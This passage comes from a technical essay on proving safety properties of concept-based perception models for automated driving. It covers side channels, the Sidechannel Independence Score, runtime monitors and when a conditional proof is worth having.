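A safety argument therefore has to connect errors in single frames with dangerous sequences of errors. *The missing link* (2021) uses a separate formula for each set of driving conditions to bound the probability of a dangerous sequence from the single-frame error rates. In its example, a car repeatedly makes errors in locating an oncoming vehicle, so it estimates the vehicle's speed incorrectly and makes a hazardous left turn.

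An object can lack a stable symbol even when sensors detect it. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, several sensors on an Uber test vehicle detected the pedestrian. But according to *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022), the perception system did not consistently assign the pedestrian one class, so the vehicle could not predict the pedestrian's path. One requirement the paper gives as an example would address this by requiring the system to classify a new object within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

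Timing also affects how much a miss matters. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) studies the detection of other aircraft and finds that misses add the most risk when there is just enough time left to avoid a collision. This suggests measuring a car's miss rate separately at the distances where the car must begin to brake.

### Side channels

The rounding step assumes that $f$ reads only concept scores. With a side channel, $f$ also reads features $r$ computed from the image, and the proof has to show that

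$$f(1, r)=\text{brake} \quad \text{for every possible } r.$$

A proof that considers only the concepts does not settle this. Suppose the "obstacle" bit is always correct and a side channel indicates whether the obstacle is a bag or a pedestrian. With the channel fixed at "pedestrian", $f$ passes the check for both values of the bit, 0 and 1, but the running model still drives over bags.

The proof fails in the same way when the leakage is benign. In the four-bird example, a side channel that holds only the bird's size meets both of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions. If someone checks $f$ with the size fixed at "large", the rule "black wings implies crow" passes. But the side channel lets the running model correctly answer "blackbird" for a small bird with black wings, so the rule is false for the running model.

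A proof can cover a side channel if it allows for everything the channel might do. Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, built a model that learns a short list of logical rules for each task. A network that reads the image chooses a rule, and the model applies it to concept scores thresholded at 50%. The verifier treats the choice of rule, which is the side channel, as unknown and accepts a property only if it holds whichever rule the network selects. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* uses the same encoding.

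Suppose one rule for braking is "obstacle" and the other is "obstacle and not bag". Under either rule, the car brakes only if there is an obstacle, so the verifier can prove that. It cannot prove that the car brakes for every obstacle, because under the second rule the car does not brake for a bag.

Each rule is a list of conditions joined by "and", so it is true for every obstacle only if "obstacle" is its sole condition or it has no conditions. A guarantee of braking for every obstacle therefore allows only two rules, "brake if there is an obstacle" and "always brake". The side channel can then add braking but not cancel it, so it cannot be used to ignore bags.

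Debot and colleagues verified on photographs of faces that the model never predicts wavy hair when its "bald" score is 1. The proof is exact for the model's own concepts. But average concept accuracy on that dataset was 86.8%, so the grounding step, from the model's concepts to what the photograph shows, remains far from certain.

For other designs, Debot and Marra (2025) use the Sidechannel Independence Score in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*. It measures how often the model's answer stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the image. A rule proved for the model with that change also holds for the deployed model on every image where the two answers agree.

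However, the score is an average over all images. If obstacles appear in 2% of scenes, the score can be 98% even when the answers differ in every scene with an obstacle. The score also has sampling error. For a measured score of 60% on 1,000 test images, Debot and Marra give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they use gives about 56% to 64%.

They found that models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their side channels, even when adding handwritten digits, a task the concepts are enough to solve. Penalising differences between the two answers removed this reliance in models whose label predictors could compute the sum from the concepts. Models with linear label predictors could not be both accurate and independent of the side channel.

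### The case for a conditional proof

A proof with an unproved premise can still be useful. Cheng and colleagues propose to "conditionally accept" their proof about the Audi network while the runtime monitor checks its premise. They consider the monitor necessary even without a proof, because unusual values can reveal gaps in the training data or unfamiliar driving conditions.

Every proof about a physical machine has premises, such as working brakes and enough grip on the road. When a premise is stated, engineers know what to measure. If the rounding step holds, obstacles appear in 1% of scenes, and the score misses the obstacle in 0.5% of those scenes, then the car fails to brake for an obstacle in at most 0.005% of scenes.

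The same test scenes could show directly how often the car fails to brake, so the proof adds little for a single rule and an $f$ as simple as the one in the driving example. It adds more when $f$ also takes the car's speed and other scores as inputs, because the proof covers combinations that the tests never include. Engineers can also reuse one measured miss rate for several rules, or for a new version of $f$, as long as the encoder and the driving conditions stay the same.

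A more practical risk is that people drop the premise when they repeat the result. "The car stops for every obstacle" is easier to remember than "$f$ brakes at every score from 0.5 to 1", but only the second is a theorem. Stating the theorem without the word "obstacle", and giving the miss rate next to it, makes the difference between the two claims harder to overlook.

A conditional proof has no value if its premise is known to be false, like the premise that the driving model's scores are exactly 0 or 1. A developer could replace that premise with one that a monitor can check. The verifier would prove that $f$ doesn't brake at scores of 0.05 or below and brakes at scores of 0.95 or above, and the monitor would raise a warning for any score in between. Every scene with a plastic bag, a quarter of all scenes, would then trigger a warning. If the car brakes at each warning, it obeys the rule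 in all three kinds of scene but agrees with human drivers only 75% of the time, as it does with the hard score. The monitor also can't detect a failure of grounding, because a tyre that the encoder scores at 0.02 triggers no warning.
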